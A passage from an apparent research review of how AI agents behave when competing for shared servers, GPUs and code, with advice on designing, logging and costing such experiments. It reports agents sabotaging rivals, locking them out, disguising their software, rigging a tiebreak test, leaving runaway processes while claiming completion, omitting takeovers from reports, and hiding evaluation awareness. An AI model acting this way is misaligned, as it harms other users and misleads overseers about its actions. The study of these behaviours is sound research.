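| Capacity that slows down when shared | 27.3% | 13.9% |
| Fixed pools with too little left | 51.0% | 46.5% |
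| All conflicts | 57.1% | 44.5% |

Agents interfered least when sharing only slowed things down, much as two programs can both keep running on a crowded processor or network link. In the other categories, the resource was often unavailable until the incumbent gave something up, so the agent had to find a workaround or displace the incumbent to finish. The design of the resource may therefore determine how hostile the agents in a testbed look.

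Ignorance doesn't explain most of the interference, which happened in runs where agents explicitly recognized the conflict. Agents recognized it in 64.7% of runs and interfered in 68.5% of those, compared with 36.1% of the rest. The higher rate doesn't mean that recognizing a conflict makes agents more aggressive, because an agent usually has to find the incumbent program before it can remove it.

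Instructions helped a little. Adding one sentence that told the agent the machine was shared and asked it not to affect existing work lowered the share of runs in which the agent succeeded and the incumbent failed by about six percentage points, to 38.2%. Permission to stop local programs raised that share by about the same amount. The harness also mattered. When the same model handled the same case in Claude Code and in OpenCode, its decision about whether to interfere differed in 17.9% of comparisons. The average rates for the two harnesses differed by only 1.5 points because the differences went in both directions and largely cancelled out.

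In 31.9% of the successful takeovers that Xie and colleagues audited, the agent's final answer mentioned neither the conflict nor what the agent had done about it. A testbed that relied on agents' own accounts would miss these cases, so testbeds need to check independently whether each rival's work is still running.

The incumbent was a program that could not object, negotiate or resist removal. The agents had enough privileges to remove it and could run commands without a person's approval. Xie and colleagues call their benchmark a stress test, not an estimate of how often such incidents happen in practice.

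In Anthropic's contest over one server, each episode involved three copies of the same model, each on its own virtual machine. All three were told to rewrite a Python program on a fourth machine, but each was given a different target language. None knew at first that the others existed. Each episode lasted four hours, and Anthropic ran 120 for each model.

All the models soon assumed that the others were obstructing them on purpose. They began to sabotage one another's work and protect their own, in some cases by shutting rivals out of the server or disguising their own software. At first they did not know about each other, like the agents in separate containers that Zou and colleagues described. An agent whose work is repeatedly undone without explanation has little reason to suspect that another agent is following equally legitimate instructions.

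Anthropic sorted the endings into four kinds. An episode ended by force if one agent locked the others out, by passivity if all but one refused to continue, and by truce if all agreed to stand down or settle in some other way. The rest never settled. With Claude Mythos 5, 98% of episodes (about 118 of 120) ended in a truce. This is the only share for which Anthropic gives an exact figure; the others appear only in a chart. Most episodes with Sonnet 4.6 and Opus 4.6 ended by force or never settled. Most episodes with Opus 4.8 and the Mythos models settled within two hours.

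The 98% figure is weaker evidence of restraint than it seems, because Anthropic counted some episodes with Mythos models as truces even though one agent had locked the others out before reversing this. Anthropic does not report how many episodes included at least one hostile act, the count suggested earlier for other testbeds. That count would show how often agents reached a truce without a fight.

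This contest also differs from a shortage of GPUs or requests, because at most one of the three agents' tasks could succeed, however they shared the server. Goodput is therefore a poor way to judge the result. An episode that ends by force may complete one task, while a truce in which all the agents stop to ask a human completes none, although the humans would probably prefer the truce.

A truce can also go against users' wishes. In several episodes, Mythos 5 agents agreed to hold a tournament and keep whichever version of the program ran fastest. The agent working in Rust looked for tests that would seem neutral to the others but would probably favour Rust. The losers accepted the result and gave up their own users' instructions.

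### Collisions in shared code

Several agents can read the same code without using it up, but two changes to the same lines cannot both be accepted unaltered. On shared projects, an agent usually submits its work as a pull request, a set of proposed changes that someone must merge into the main version. If another agent has already changed the same part, the request conflicts and somebody has to rework or abandon it.

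Anthropic studied coordination by having groups of 10 to 80 agents build a fantasy game over 12 hours. Each agent had its own virtual machine, and each group had a forum and a shared repository for the project's code. Even with the forum, the share of pull requests that agents merged fell as groups grew, most steeply with Sonnet 4.6 and Opus 4.6. In groups of 80, those two models opened 876 and 980 pull requests and closed few of them.

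Later models merged most of their requests, but Opus 4.8 and Mythos Preview agents shared hardly any code. Each worked mostly in its own files, so they had little to compete for. Only Sonnet 5 worked on shared files and still merged most of its changes. A high merge rate can therefore mean that agents coordinated well or that they avoided the shared resource. Anthropic averaged its results over three versions of the prompt and does not state how many times it ran each setting.

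In an early version of this experiment, all the agents started at the same time, and 18 of 30 gave their working copy of the code the same name. This looks like the crowding in the Tokyo experiments, where agents with identical prompts chose the same server.

Public projects provide more evidence, but it is harder to interpret. *AI Agent Pull Requests on GitHub* (2026) replayed the merging of 747 pairs of pull requests that had been open at the same time. Textual conflicts occurred in 19.8% of pairs from the same type of agent and 41.7% of pairs from different types. The contention was live because outsiders used the same projects, but no one assigned the agents to projects or ran them more than once.

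The comparison looks much weaker after a reanalysis in *Asymmetric Repository Lineage Modeling and Verifier-Guided Coordination in Concurrent AI Coding Agents* (2026). The replayed sample deliberately overrepresented mixed pairs, so its overall rates do not describe GitHub as a whole. Projects that attract several types of agent may also be more prone to conflicts for other reasons. Among the 60 projects with usable pairs of both kinds, 28.3% had conflicts in same-type pairs and 43.3% had them in mixed pairs. A difference that large could arise by chance about 8% of the time (p = 0.078), so the paper does not claim that mixing agents from different companies causes more conflicts. It cites an earlier finding that 79.4% of agents' pull requests in a set of 33,596 were open at the same time as another agent's request in the same project, so the opportunity for conflict is common.

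Even agents that work for the same user can interfere with one another. *When Sub-Agents Work in Parallel* (2026) examined long coding tasks in which a main agent hands pieces of work to helpers. In one task, two helpers each deleted and recreated the same temporary folder for their own tests, so each could destroy files that the other was using. The helpers had nothing to gain from this conflict, which arose only because they had picked the same folder.

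Few studies in this area repeat their runs yet. *Claim Plane* (2026) is an exception. It studied software that decides which agent may change which code before either starts writing. Following a plan fixed in advance, it tested 30 pairs of features under four arrangements with three random seeds each, for 360 runs. It measured the software's effect on reliability, but a study of how agents behave as rivals could use the same design.

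### Work that nobody stopped

Agents can also use up a resource when no other agent is competing for it. In *Agents of Chaos*, Shapira, Wendler and colleagues (2026) gave six agents their own virtual machines, email accounts and access to a chat service, and invited twenty researchers to try to break them over two weeks. Four agents ran on Kimi K2.5 and two on Claude Opus 4.6. Uncontrolled resource use was one of the failures they looked for. The agents did not compete for a limited resource, and testers provoked most of the excess use, so the study shows how agents may use a resource but not how they treat each other when it runs short.

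The researchers tried four times to draw agents into endless activity. In the first attempt, an agent asked to watch for file changes checked for about three minutes, saw none and stopped. In the second, the agent had to update the file it was watching. It started two background programs with no end condition and reported that the job was done. When a researcher asked what would happen with ten such files, the agent correctly described the waste but left the programs running. In the third, two agents had a confused conversation for six minutes before one of them ended it.

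In the fourth attempt, two agents had instructions to answer each other's messages and add a question each time. Neither had any reason to stop, and they kept going for at least nine days, using about 60,000 tokens, or about 6,700 a day. One such conversation would use little of a shared limit, but many could use it up.

Storage ran out much faster. A researcher sent an agent more than ten emails with attachments of about 10 megabytes each, and the mail server stopped working. The agents had also agreed to record every exchange with that researcher in a file, which grew each time. They did not warn their owner about either problem. On a shared server, this would have cut off the other users.

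These are single cases. Shapira and colleagues explain in a later version that they wanted to show that such failures exist, not to estimate how often they happen. They also ignored the security advice for OpenClaw, the software that ran the agents, against giving untrusted people direct access to the agents. They published raw logs, so other researchers can check what the agents and testers wrote.

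In one of their examples, even without a hostile tester, an agent instructed to check its email and respond when appropriate kept answering messages it had already answered, because nobody had told it when to stop. The researchers first asked it to devise its own way of keeping track, and after several days of adjustments they limited it to unread messages.

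## Testing whether real contention changes behaviour

Agents on real machines took actions that the described games did not offer. A real resource may change how agents behave, but no recent preprint on language-model agents appears to test this directly by running the same contention both as a described game and on a real resource, with everything else held equal.

### The closest existing study

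Kumar, Bharathwaj and Jurgens (2026) came closest to such a test in *Cooperative Profiles Predict Multi-Agent LLM Team Performance in AI for Science Workflows*, which examines whether a model's play in games described to it predicts how well it works on a shared budget. They had 41 open-weight models (models that anyone can download and run) play six economic games. In one, ten players share a pool of 100 units and each can take up to ten. The program triples whatever is left and divides it equally, so each unit taken earns the taker 1 and reduces the shared payout by 3.

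The same models then worked as four successive teams of two or three agents, which analysed a dataset and wrote a scientific report. The teams shared one budget of between $0.50 and $10, and the work stayed incomplete if the budget ran out. A language model scored the reports from 0 to 1 for accuracy, quality and completeness. There were 17,388 such runs.

Models that took more from the pool in the game tended to write less accurate reports with higher quality scores. In a second version of the game, where players could pay to punish those who took too much, both relationships reversed. Being one standard deviation greedier than average was associated with a quality score 0.65 higher in the first game and 0.52 lower in the second. Because the two games are nearly identical, such large and opposite effects suggest that the statistical model could not separate two closely related measures.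 Kumar and colleagues claim only that play in the games is associated with results at work.

Prompting agents to think about what the other players were thinking moved play in the games towards the best outcome for the group, but in the report-writing teams it improved only completeness. Effects found in games may therefore not transfer to other tasks.

This is still far from a matched comparison, because the games and the workflows had different tasks, prompts and group structures. All the teams in a workflow were also working on the same report, so none could gain at another's expense.

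### What the separate studies suggest

Existing studies suggest that real contention differs from simulated contention in three ways. When resources are real, agents take actions that the designers did not list as options, they run short of resources that nobody thought to track, and faster agents can beat slower ones.

Crowding looks more similar in both settings, since identical agents tended to make the same choice in each. Anthropic also saw this in its own repeated prisoner's dilemma, a game where each player gains by betraying the other but both do better if neither does. Although the agents could talk, they all settled on the same strategy and betrayed each other at the same moment.

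None of this shows that the resource caused the differences, because the two kinds of study also differ in other ways.

| | Described games | Tests on real resources |
|---|---|---|
| Model | Often small, fast or older models | Often the most capable models available |
| Task | One simple decision, repeated | Hours or days of programming or research |
| Prompt | States the capacity, and sometimes that the service is simulated | Describes the work, and may not mention rivals |
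| Runs | Usually ten or more per condition | From a single run to 120 per model |
| Permissions | Choose from a list | Run commands, sometimes with administrator rights |

The difference in any one row could produce a gap in behaviour by itself. For example, an agent with administrator rights can lock out a rival whether or not the server is real, and a single spectacular run is weak evidence of what usually happens.

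In *DelegationBench* (Pochampally, 2026), ten models judged 48 proposed actions, such as deleting a file, by choosing to act, ask permission, ask for a missing fact or refuse. They then carried out the same scenarios as tasks with simulated tools. Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite asked permission in 47.5% of its judgments but stopped to ask in only 4.2% of the tasks, although it had a tool for asking. Every model asked less often when it had to act. But the tasks also left out the proposed action, used a different answer format and never mentioned permission, so Pochampally could not tell which change caused the drop.

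Small changes in wording can matter as much. When Pochampally put the same question in five equivalent formats, the share of cases in which a model chose to act varied by 4.2 percentage points for Claude Opus 4.8 and by 52.5 points for GPT-OSS-20B. If a contention game were equally sensitive, a researcher who wrote only one described version could mistake an effect of its wording for an effect of the real machine. Writing two or three described versions and comparing the behaviour they produce would be safer.

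### The case for described games

In a described game, researchers can see both what an agent chose and what it could have chosen. They can therefore calculate the equilibrium and the best joint plan, and tell whether a group did badly because its members were selfish, were badly informed or all made the same choice. They cannot make these calculations when agents work on a command line.

The researcher also controls what each agent knows. Yao and colleagues kept every agent in a separate session, so that none could see another's reasoning or how much another valued the resource, and a coordinator collected all the bids before announcing the result. The scripted opening rounds that Ezaki and colleagues used would be very hard to reproduce on a real cluster, where conditions change from day to day.

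Games are also quick enough to repeat. Kumar and colleagues needed a median of 1.5 minutes to run all six games once and 10.4 minutes for a single report-writing run. *Evaluating Collective Behaviour of Hundreds of LLM Agents* (2026) uses a rate-limited API shared by many assistants as its example but studies the problem through classical games. A model is asked once for a strategy in words and turns it into a program, and the programs then play the games. Such a study can include hundreds of players because it does not need a model call for every move.

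Some critics object that real agents make moves missing from a described game's menu. Defenders can reply that when a test on a real machine reveals such a move, such as sending a job to two servers, the designer can add it to the menu and measure how often agents choose it and how much it harms the group. On this view, researchers use real tests to discover behaviour and then use described games to explain it.

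### The case against them

Someone has to notice a missing move before it can be added to a game, and the harmful moves may be the least expected. If Huang and colleagues had written a game about GPU-hours instead of running a cluster, the agents could not have reserved too much memory, and nothing in the results would have shown that this move was missing.

A menu can also make agents look more careful than they are. Including "wait" in the list signals that waiting is reasonable, while an agent with a command line has to think of waiting itself. Pochampally's results fit this explanation, since models often chose to ask when the list included asking but seldom did when they had to decide on their own to use the tool, though the other changes could also explain the drop.

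Results from a described game can be checked against theory, but the check itself can be wrong. *Auditing Game-Theoretic Measures of Strategic Reasoning in LLMs* (2026) corrects errors in its own first release. When the software could not read a model's answer, it recorded a default value as the model's choice. The study compared play with the wrong equilibrium, and an unnoticed zero in the analysis produced a false finding about how models respond to framing. A described game has no real machine whose visible failure could reveal such errors.

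In Pochampally's data, each model tended to use the proposed tool more often in scenarios where it more often judged that it should act, with correlations between 0.41 and 0.75. But the models that most often judged that they should act were not the ones that used the tool most often. If contention works the same way, a described game would predict fairly well which conditions cause crowding, but it would be a poor basis for choosing which model to put on a shared server.

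Which side is right therefore depends on how much of a group's lost work comes from actions that described games don't offer, such as scripts, hoarding and sabotage. Described games capture the main problem only if most of the lost work comes from agents choosing the same server. A matched comparison could measure how much comes from each.

### Changing one thing at a time

*SayDo* (Alt, 2026), a study of robots, offers a model for the design. It tested six models on eleven tasks in which something in the scene made an otherwise harmless instruction harmful. One task was to put a sample in a fridge, but the sample was a *Salmonella* culture and the fridge was for chemicals. Each task came in six settings, ranging from a chat question about an imagined robot to control of a simulated robot arm. With one exception, each setting differed from the one before it in a single respect.

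Across all the models, the share of episodes with a harmful action rose from 14% in chat to 47% with the simulated arm. The share rose steeply for the three open-weight models, including from 2% to 80% for DeepSeek V4.1 Flash, but showed no measurable increase for the three closed models. A study of contention that tested only one model could therefore find that realism has a large effect or none, depending on the model.

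The same approach would work for contention. Suppose twelve agents each have ten documents to translate in ten minutes. One translation server accepts eight requests a minute and another accepts four. The agents need 120 translations and the servers can accept 120 requests in that time, so the load ratio is 1. If every agent always chooses the faster server, the group gets only 80 translations.

Four versions of this task lead from a described game to a real resource.

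| Version | How agents act | Timing | What decides which requests succeed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Menu game | Choose a server or wait | Ten rounds | Formula |
| Tools in rounds | Use a command line | Ten rounds | Formula |
| Tools in clock time | Use a command line | Ten minutes | Formula |
| Real servers | Use a command line | Ten minutes | Two working servers |

A researcher could build and run them as follows.

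1. **Measure demand.** Run one agent alone on the real servers and check that it translates about one document a minute. If it is faster or slower, change the servers' limits or the deadline until the load ratio is 1 again. Otherwise the versions in clock time will have a different degree of scarcity from the versions in rounds.

2. **Fix the information.** Write one description of the servers' capacities, the number of agents, the deadline and the text of a refusal, and use it word for word in every version. Prepare translations in advance, so that a successful request returns the same kind of text whether or not a server produced it. If one version calls the service simulated, as the prompt in the Tokyo experiments did, all of them should.

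3. **Replace the menu with tools.** Agents can now read files, write scripts and send a document to both servers, but the program still waits for everyone before it announces the results of a round. Any change in the group's work at this step comes from the wider choice of actions and from having to think of them.

4. **Replace rounds with clock time.** The simulated servers now open places continuously, so a slow agent can lose a place to a fast one, and a script that retries every second is worth writing.

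5. **Replace the formula with working servers.** The limits stay the same, but connections can now drop, memory can run out, and a translation can take longer than usual because other translations are in progress.

The order of the steps affects how much change each one appears to cause. A script that retries constantly gains nothing when the program waits for every agent to act, so the effect of tools may appear only when clock time is introduced, and the researcher would attribute it to speed. One extra version, in which agents choose from a menu in clock time, would show how much of the change requires both tools and clock time. Testing every combination of the three features would take eight versions.

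Two versions of a test may also differ in more ways than the researcher intended. In one of Alt's tasks, models were told to pick up a mug that was really a picture on a monitor. The text version described the mug as "on the screen", which most models took to mean that a mug was standing on the monitor. Models made the harmful move in 50 of 60 episodes with the text version, compared with 30 of 60 when they could see the camera images. Pochampally reviewed 24 pairs of scenarios meant to differ in a single feature and found that 13 also differed in something else. When those pairs were excluded, the effect of higher stakes on GPT-5.6 Sol's decisions fell from 41.7 points to 12.0. Someone who did not write the prompts should therefore read each pair of versions and list every difference.

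All versions should run over the same days, in random order, because a provider's model can behave differently from one batch to the next, as happened in the Tokyo experiments. A researcher who ran the menu game in March and the real servers in May could mistake such a shift for an effect of realism.

### Separating the models from the software

Some of the change between versions will come from the machine. Scripted agents, which follow fixed rules in the same harness, can be used to measure how much. In the translation example, one script could assign eight agents to the larger server and four to the smaller, which would fill every place in the menu game. Another could have each agent choose the larger server at random two times in three, which would fill about 89% of the places on average. A third could send every agent to the larger server, which would fill 67%.

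Suppose the random script fills 89% of the places in the clock-time simulation and 81% on the real servers, while the language models fill 85% and 70%. The script made the same choices in both, so its 8-point loss must come from dropped connections, delays and other effects of the machine. The models lost 15 points, and the extra 7-point loss suggests that they reacted badly to those effects.

*Is Lying an Emergent Behaviour in LLMs?* (2026) used rule-based agents to separate the mechanics of a sustainability game from the behaviour of the models playing it. Both kinds of agent had the same rules and starting resources, but their behaviour could not be matched directly because the rule-based agents had explicit preferences for production and attack, while the models had only a prompt. No single scripted agent is therefore the right comparison, so a testbed should include several.

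Automatic retries need a separate control, because turning them off changed the outcome for most of the scripted agents in one *HiveMind* scenario. In the translation example, the two clock-time versions should each run once with automatic retries and once without. The runs with retries show what would happen in ordinary use. When retries are off, every repeated request comes from a model's decision or from a script it wrote. Those runs are the fairer comparison with the menu game, which has no automatic retries.

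The rest of the harness could matter too. *AgentLens* (2026) measured ten agent frameworks on the same 11 programming tasks, so differences in the work could not explain differences in resource use. Alt ran one model through two harnesses and got similar results, with 28 harmful episodes against 27 in one setting and 35 against 38 in another. That is reassuring, but it covers only one model and an earlier version of the tasks. A contention study could repeat its most important comparison in a second harness.

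### How many groups to run

The sample size in these experiments is the number of groups, not the number of agents, because agents in a group share servers. When one agent takes a place, another loses it, and a single agent's retry script can change the results of the rest of the group. An experiment with sixteen groups of twelve therefore has 192 agents but a sample size of sixteen.

A standard formula shows how much this matters. If *m* agents form a group and the correlation between their results is *ρ*, the sample is worth the number of agents divided by

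$$1 + (m-1)\rho$$

With 12 agents and a correlation of 0.3, the divisor is 4.3, so 192 agents provide about as much information as 45 independent ones. A researcher who treated all 192 as independent would often find differences that were due only to chance.

It is simpler to calculate one number for each group, such as the share of the 120 places that ended in a finished translation, and compare those. The number of groups needed for each version is then

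$$n = \frac{2\,(z_{1-\alpha/2} + z_{1-\beta})^2\,\sigma^2}{\delta^2}$$

where *δ* is the smallest difference worth detecting and *σ* is the standard deviation between groups in the same version. The two *z* values depend on how much risk of error the researcher accepts. They are 1.96 for a 5% chance of finding a difference that does not exist and 0.84 for an 80% chance of finding one that does, known as 80% power. To detect a difference of 10 percentage points, or 12 translations, when groups vary with a standard deviation of 10 points, the calculation is

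$$n = \frac{2\,(1.96 + 0.84)^2 \times 10^2}{10^2} \approx 15.7$$

or about 16 groups for each version. (The formula is an approximation, and an exact calculation for a *t*-test gives 17.) Four versions would need 64 groups and 768 agent sessions.

The number of groups needed depends heavily on the assumptions. Each version needs 63 groups instead of 16 if the standard deviation between groups is 20 points rather than 10, or if the difference to detect is 5 points. Testing three steps also raises the chance of a false positive, and dividing the 5% risk among them raises the requirement from 16 groups to 21. Estimating the standard deviation requires a pilot, and it may be larger on real servers, where a single crash can ruin a group's result.

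Alt's study had too small a sample to distinguish the effects of most individual steps from chance. Alt treated the eleven tasks as the sample because episodes of the same task resemble one another. The total increase of 33 points was clear, with a 95% interval from 22 to 43. Four of the five steps added between 7 and 11 points each, but only one of those increases, from a written scene to an image, was distinguishable from chance. A contention study of similar size could show that realism matters without identifying which part of it does.

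The example also covers only one task, translating documents, so even sixty-four groups would not show whether the result holds for GPU queues or shared memory. Testing that would require several kinds of task, with each task counted as one sample, as in Alt's design.

### Whether agents think it is a test

Agents may behave differently in a described game because they recognize it as a test. Among Alt's episodes with visible reasoning, models suspected an evaluation in 19% of episodes that asked for a single answer and 6% of episodes where they controlled a robot step by step. Each of the three open-weight models caused harm less often when it suspected an evaluation. For DeepSeek V4.1 Flash, 24% of episodes with suspicion were harmful, compared with 39% of those without. If agents also share more politely when they suspect a test, moving to a real server would make them look more selfish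 even if the resource itself had no effect.

Counting the agents' remarks about being tested is not enough to rule out that they recognise the test. *A Model Organism for Studying Unverbalized Evaluation Awareness* (2026) describes a model that can infer from cues in a prompt that it is being evaluated, but whose training suppresses any mention of this in its reasoning. Ordinary models may also recognise evaluations without saying so, to some extent.

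The *UK AISI Alignment Evaluation Case-Study* (2026), from Britain's AI Security Institute, separates suspicion caused by the task from suspicion caused by the environment. In the translation example, twelve agents with too few places may look like an experiment in every version, so suspicion from the task should affect all versions about equally. Suspicion from the environment, such as a bare list of options or an empty virtual machine, affects only some of them. The case study also distinguishes models that mention a test unprompted from models that can recognize one when asked. A researcher could measure both, but should ask a copy of the agent after the run, because asking during the run would suggest to the agent that it is being tested.

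Designers can make the environment look less like a test. *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment* (2026) found signs of test recognition roughly a hundred to a thousand times as often in traditional alignment evaluations as in real use. In simulations of real use, the rates were within a factor of 2.6 of the real ones. For contention, this suggests using documents and file systems copied from working projects. Alt also placed one or two ordinary tasks before each hazardous one, because in early versions models that met the hazard immediately often suspected a test. Agents could likewise translate a few documents on an uncrowded server before the shortage begins.

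A researcher could also test how believing the service is real affects the agents by running the real servers twice, once with the usual prompt and once with an added sentence that calls the service a simulation. If that sentence changes the group's work as much as replacing the formula with working servers does, the agents' beliefs could explain much of the apparent effect of a real resource.

### Evidence from people

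Economists have long compared people's real and hypothetical choices in experiments, and the results depend on the stakes. In 2002, Charles Holt and Susan Laury had people choose between safer and riskier lotteries. People chose the safer lottery more often when the researchers multiplied real prizes by twenty or more, but their choices hardly changed when the larger prizes were hypothetical. Colin Camerer and Robin Hogarth's earlier review of 74 experiments found that payment most often had no effect on average performance, though it usually made results less variable.

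These findings do not transfer directly to agents, which earn no money, but they suggest comparing the spread of results as well as the averages. Groups under described and real contention could finish the same number of translations on average, while one condition produced far more disasters.

A closer parallel is Mirage, an auction system that divided time on a testbed of 148 wireless sensors among research projects, whose members bid with a virtual currency. In 2005, its developers reported that users had learned to game it. Some bid very little when they saw that demand was low, and some kept revising their bids after seeing what others had offered. The currency had no value outside the system, so access to the sensors was enough to make users behave strategically.

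Mirage's users had months to learn these tricks and could talk to one another. Zou and colleagues point out that people who share a server usually notice when it is overloaded and can coordinate, which agents in separate containers generally can't do. An agent in a ten-minute run has neither advantage, so if a matched comparison of short, separate runs found little gaming on the real servers, that result might not apply to agents that use them every day. To test for learning, the same group of agents could do twenty runs in a row, keeping notes from one run to the next, both in the menu game and on the real servers.

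## What realism costs in control, money and safety

A researcher who saves every answer from the menu game can rerun it later and get exactly the same result. Researchers can't do this with the version on real servers, because requests arrive in an order that depends on network delays and on how long each model takes to answer, and that order changes from run to run. The real version also costs more and can harm people who never agreed to take part.

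### What repeats and what does not

Qian (2026), in *Information Limits and Attractor Dynamics in Economies of Frontier LLM Agents*, shows how repeatable a described game can be. In one experiment, agents running on Claude Opus 4.8 bet against each other for shares of a fixed pool of wealth. In another, groups of 20 chose positions that paid different amounts. Qian published the predictions and the rules for judging them before the runs, and stored every model response under a key made from the full request. Repeating a request returns the stored response for free, so anyone can recompute the results from a 19.9-megabyte file. When Qian had to replace the computer partway through, the new one replayed the finished runs from the stored responses at no cost.

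Replaying stored answers reproduces one set of results, but it doesn't show whether the model would answer the same way again. Ezaki and colleagues could replay their saved runs exactly, including the lotteries, even though new answers varied from one date to the next. They warn that a provider can change a model's weights without changing its name.

Setting the temperature to zero, so that the model always picks its most likely next token, doesn't guarantee identical answers to the same prompt on a shared service. *The Token Not Taken* (2026) explains that a provider usually processes several customers' prompts together in a batch. The batch size can change the order in which the hardware adds numbers, which changes the rounding. When two tokens are almost equally likely, this can change which one the model picks, and the rest of the answer then diverges.

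This matters more than usual when agents compete for the model they run on. If twelve agents share one model server, each agent's text may depend slightly on which others sent requests at the same moment. *BlockLock* (2026) describes how to prevent this by fixing the batch size. Fixing it would probably change how many requests the server can handle, so a researcher should do it before measuring the load ratio. Identical text is rarely necessary, though. *Inference for Reasoning Models* (2026) recommends comparing task outcomes under paired conditions unless a product or audit requires identical text. In the translation example, the outcome is the number of finished translations.

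Failed calls are also harder to handle on a real resource. Ezaki and colleagues excluded 2,158 of their 66,460 requests, and they could repeat a call after a communication failure because the simulated round waited for every answer. On a real server, other agents carry on while one agent's connection is down. They may take its place, and repeating the call later doesn't restore it.

RSI Arena lost control of its experimental conditions in the second stage, when a storage fault stopped the agents' sessions while the platform kept charging them for GPU time. Huang and colleagues credited back about 51 GPU-hours in total, so two agents finished above their nominal allowance of 500 GPU-hours. The credit restored the budgets but could not return the queue to its state before the fault.

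The organizers also changed the rules during the first stage by capping memory reservations. No comparison group kept the old rules, and two agents had recently joined with full budgets, so nobody can separate the effect of the cap from that of the newcomers. The cap made sense for a study of how well agents train models. In a study of competition, it would be better to let the run finish, or to stop it and start new groups under the new rule.

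### What to log

A good log can't make a real run repeatable, but it lets other researchers check the measures and try different ones. It should include:

- **Model calls.** Save each request and response in full, with the date, the model's name and the settings actually sent. *LPS-Bench* (2026), which reached some models through third-party gateways, could not verify the exact model revisions, and it did not record its retries separately.
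- **Requests at the resource.** Record when each request arrived, which process sent it, what happened to it and when it finished. Use the resource's own clock. If the agents' clocks differ by 200 milliseconds, the log can reverse the order of two requests that arrived 100 milliseconds apart.
- **The state of the resource.** Save the queue, the free capacity and any hardware faults every few seconds.
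- **Software versions.** *PACE* (2026), a study of permissions for agents that use tools, keeps a list of the exact versions of its code, container, prompts and models, along with the random seed and any technical failures.
- **Human actions.** Write down every rule change, restart and credit, with its time. The ten agents in RSI Arena went through 57 sessions, partly because model providers failed and the organizers updated the platform.
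- **Finished work.** Check the output itself. Step 5 Preview, an agent in RSI Arena, found that two of its "new" models were unchanged copies, because the training had crashed while the cluster recorded the jobs as completed.

On a shared machine, the log may also capture other people's names, files and commands. *Chronicle* (2026), a tool for replaying agent runs, removes secrets and personal data before writing anything to disk, which is safer than cleaning up the files afterwards.

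Replaying a log has limits. *The Log is the Agent* (2026) describes a log of tool responses keyed by the tool's name and the call's arguments. For a busy queue, the key would also need the call's place in the sequence, since an agent can send the same request twice and succeed only the second time. *Replayable Financial Agents* (2026) points out that a fixed list of responses fails as soon as the agent asks something new. If an agent sends an extra request during a replay, the log doesn't record which rival would have lost its place.

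A researcher can still repeat single decisions. Suppose an agent in a real run has a request refused and then writes a script that retries it constantly. The researcher can load the agent's saved conversation up to the refusal and ask the model fifty times what it would do next. The answers show how often the model says it would write such a script, but not how rival agents would have reacted.

### What the experiments cost

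Qian's study cost $138.76 in API charges, or about a third of a cent per call, for 43,074 calls with 16.67 million input tokens and 2.13 million output tokens. RSI Arena, which ran each agent once, took roughly 13,000 GPU-hours, plus about $5,000 for API calls and other costs. Huang and colleagues estimate that the total would have been about $47,000 if they had rented the GPUs at cloud prices, which is about 340 times the cost of Qian's study.

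Their estimate implies a price of about $3.23 per GPU-hour. At that price, the agents' own 6,905 GPU-hours and $1,050 of API calls in the first stage cost about $23,400. Sixteen repeats would cost about $374,000, not counting trial runs or evaluation of the finished models.

Most of that money would buy trained models, which a study of competition doesn't need. The translation example is much cheaper. It has four versions with 16 groups of twelve agents each, and the two clock-time versions also need 16 groups each for the comparison with and without automatic retries. The estimate below rests on these assumptions:

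- **Menu game.** Each agent makes ten calls of 1,000 tokens, or 1,920 calls in all.
- **Versions with tools.** Each session uses 50,000 to 500,000 tokens, the range that *HiveMind* gives for a coding agent. An agent usually sends its whole conversation with every call, so 30 calls with an average of 8,000 tokens already add up to 240,000.
- **Token prices.** The cheap model costs $0.20 per million tokens and the expensive one $7.38. The first figure uses the rates that Huang and colleagues give for MiniMax M3.1 Flash ($0.15 per million input tokens and $0.60 per million output tokens), with output making up 11% of the total, as in Qian's study. The second is Qian's total cost divided by the tokens, which is slightly high because the total includes trial runs on another model.
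- **Servers.** Two rented GPUs, at $3.23 an hour each, run the translation servers for 32 groups. Each group takes 20 minutes, including the time to reset everything.

| Part of the experiment | Cheap model | Expensive model |
|---|---|---|
| Menu game, 192 sessions | $0.39 | $14 |
| Three versions with tools, 576 sessions | $6–58 | $213–2,126 |
| Extra groups for the retry comparison, 384 sessions | $4–39 | $142–1,417 |
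| Translation servers, 21 GPU-hours | $69 | $69 |
| **Total** | **$79–166** | **$437–3,626** |

The real servers add only $69. With the expensive model, most of the money goes on the extra tokens agents use when they have tools, which bring the total to 5 to 50 times that of the menu game. Some of those tokens may cost less, because MiniMax charges a tenth of the usual price for input its servers have recently processed. If that discount applied to all the input, the cheap model would cost about $0.08 per million tokens instead of $0.20.

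The estimate leaves out staff time, the machines the agents work on and failed runs. *Adaptive KV Retention for LLM Agents at Human-Approval Timescales* (2026), a study of how servers manage memory for agents, used about 70 GPU-hours for its published experiments but 250 to 300 for the whole project, including exploratory and invalidated runs. Budgeting four times the estimate would therefore be sensible, bringing the upper figure for the expensive model to about $14,500. The study's 15 live runs alone took 14 hours and 55 GPU-hours, while replaying recorded traffic took minutes on ordinary processors.

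### What sandboxes leave out and live services add

A sandbox keeps outsiders away from the resource, but it also removes the traffic that makes live services hard to predict. A researcher can restore some of that traffic by replaying recorded requests from a real service. Groups are then easier to compare because they can all face the same traffic. But recorded requests don't react to the agents, while real users might give up, come back in the evening or complain to an administrator when the queue gets long.

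A testbed can sandbox one resource and still depend on live services for others. In RSI Arena, no outsider competed for the GPUs, but the agents had access to the public internet, and their model calls went to outside providers. Grok 4.7 downloaded a finished model that NVIDIA had trained from the same base model and used that model's answers as training data, though not for its final model. The rules allowed this. Researchers who call a testbed sandboxed should therefore say which resources are sandboxed.

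On a live API, other customers affect speed and refusals, and the provider can change its limits in the middle of a study. The researcher usually can't see which of these caused a change in the results. If refusals double on the third day, the agents may have become more aggressive, or the provider may have become busier. A small program that sends the same request every minute from a separate account could help distinguish these two causes, provided the limits apply to each account separately.

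The provider's terms of use may also prohibit load tests or using several accounts to get around a limit. An agent that opens a second account could then put the researcher in breach, even if the prompt never suggested doing so. The safest approach is to ask the provider for written permission and a limit that applies only to the experiment, but that arrangement is close to a sandbox.

Reid and colleagues distinguish systems in which one organization governs every agent, systems in which several organizations share agreed rules, and open environments with no central authority. The operator can apply fewer controls alone as a system moves away from governance by a single organization. On a private server, the researcher can stop everything. On a university cluster, an administrator has to agree to the limits and may have to enforce them. On the public internet, the researcher can stop only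 their own agents.

### Containment

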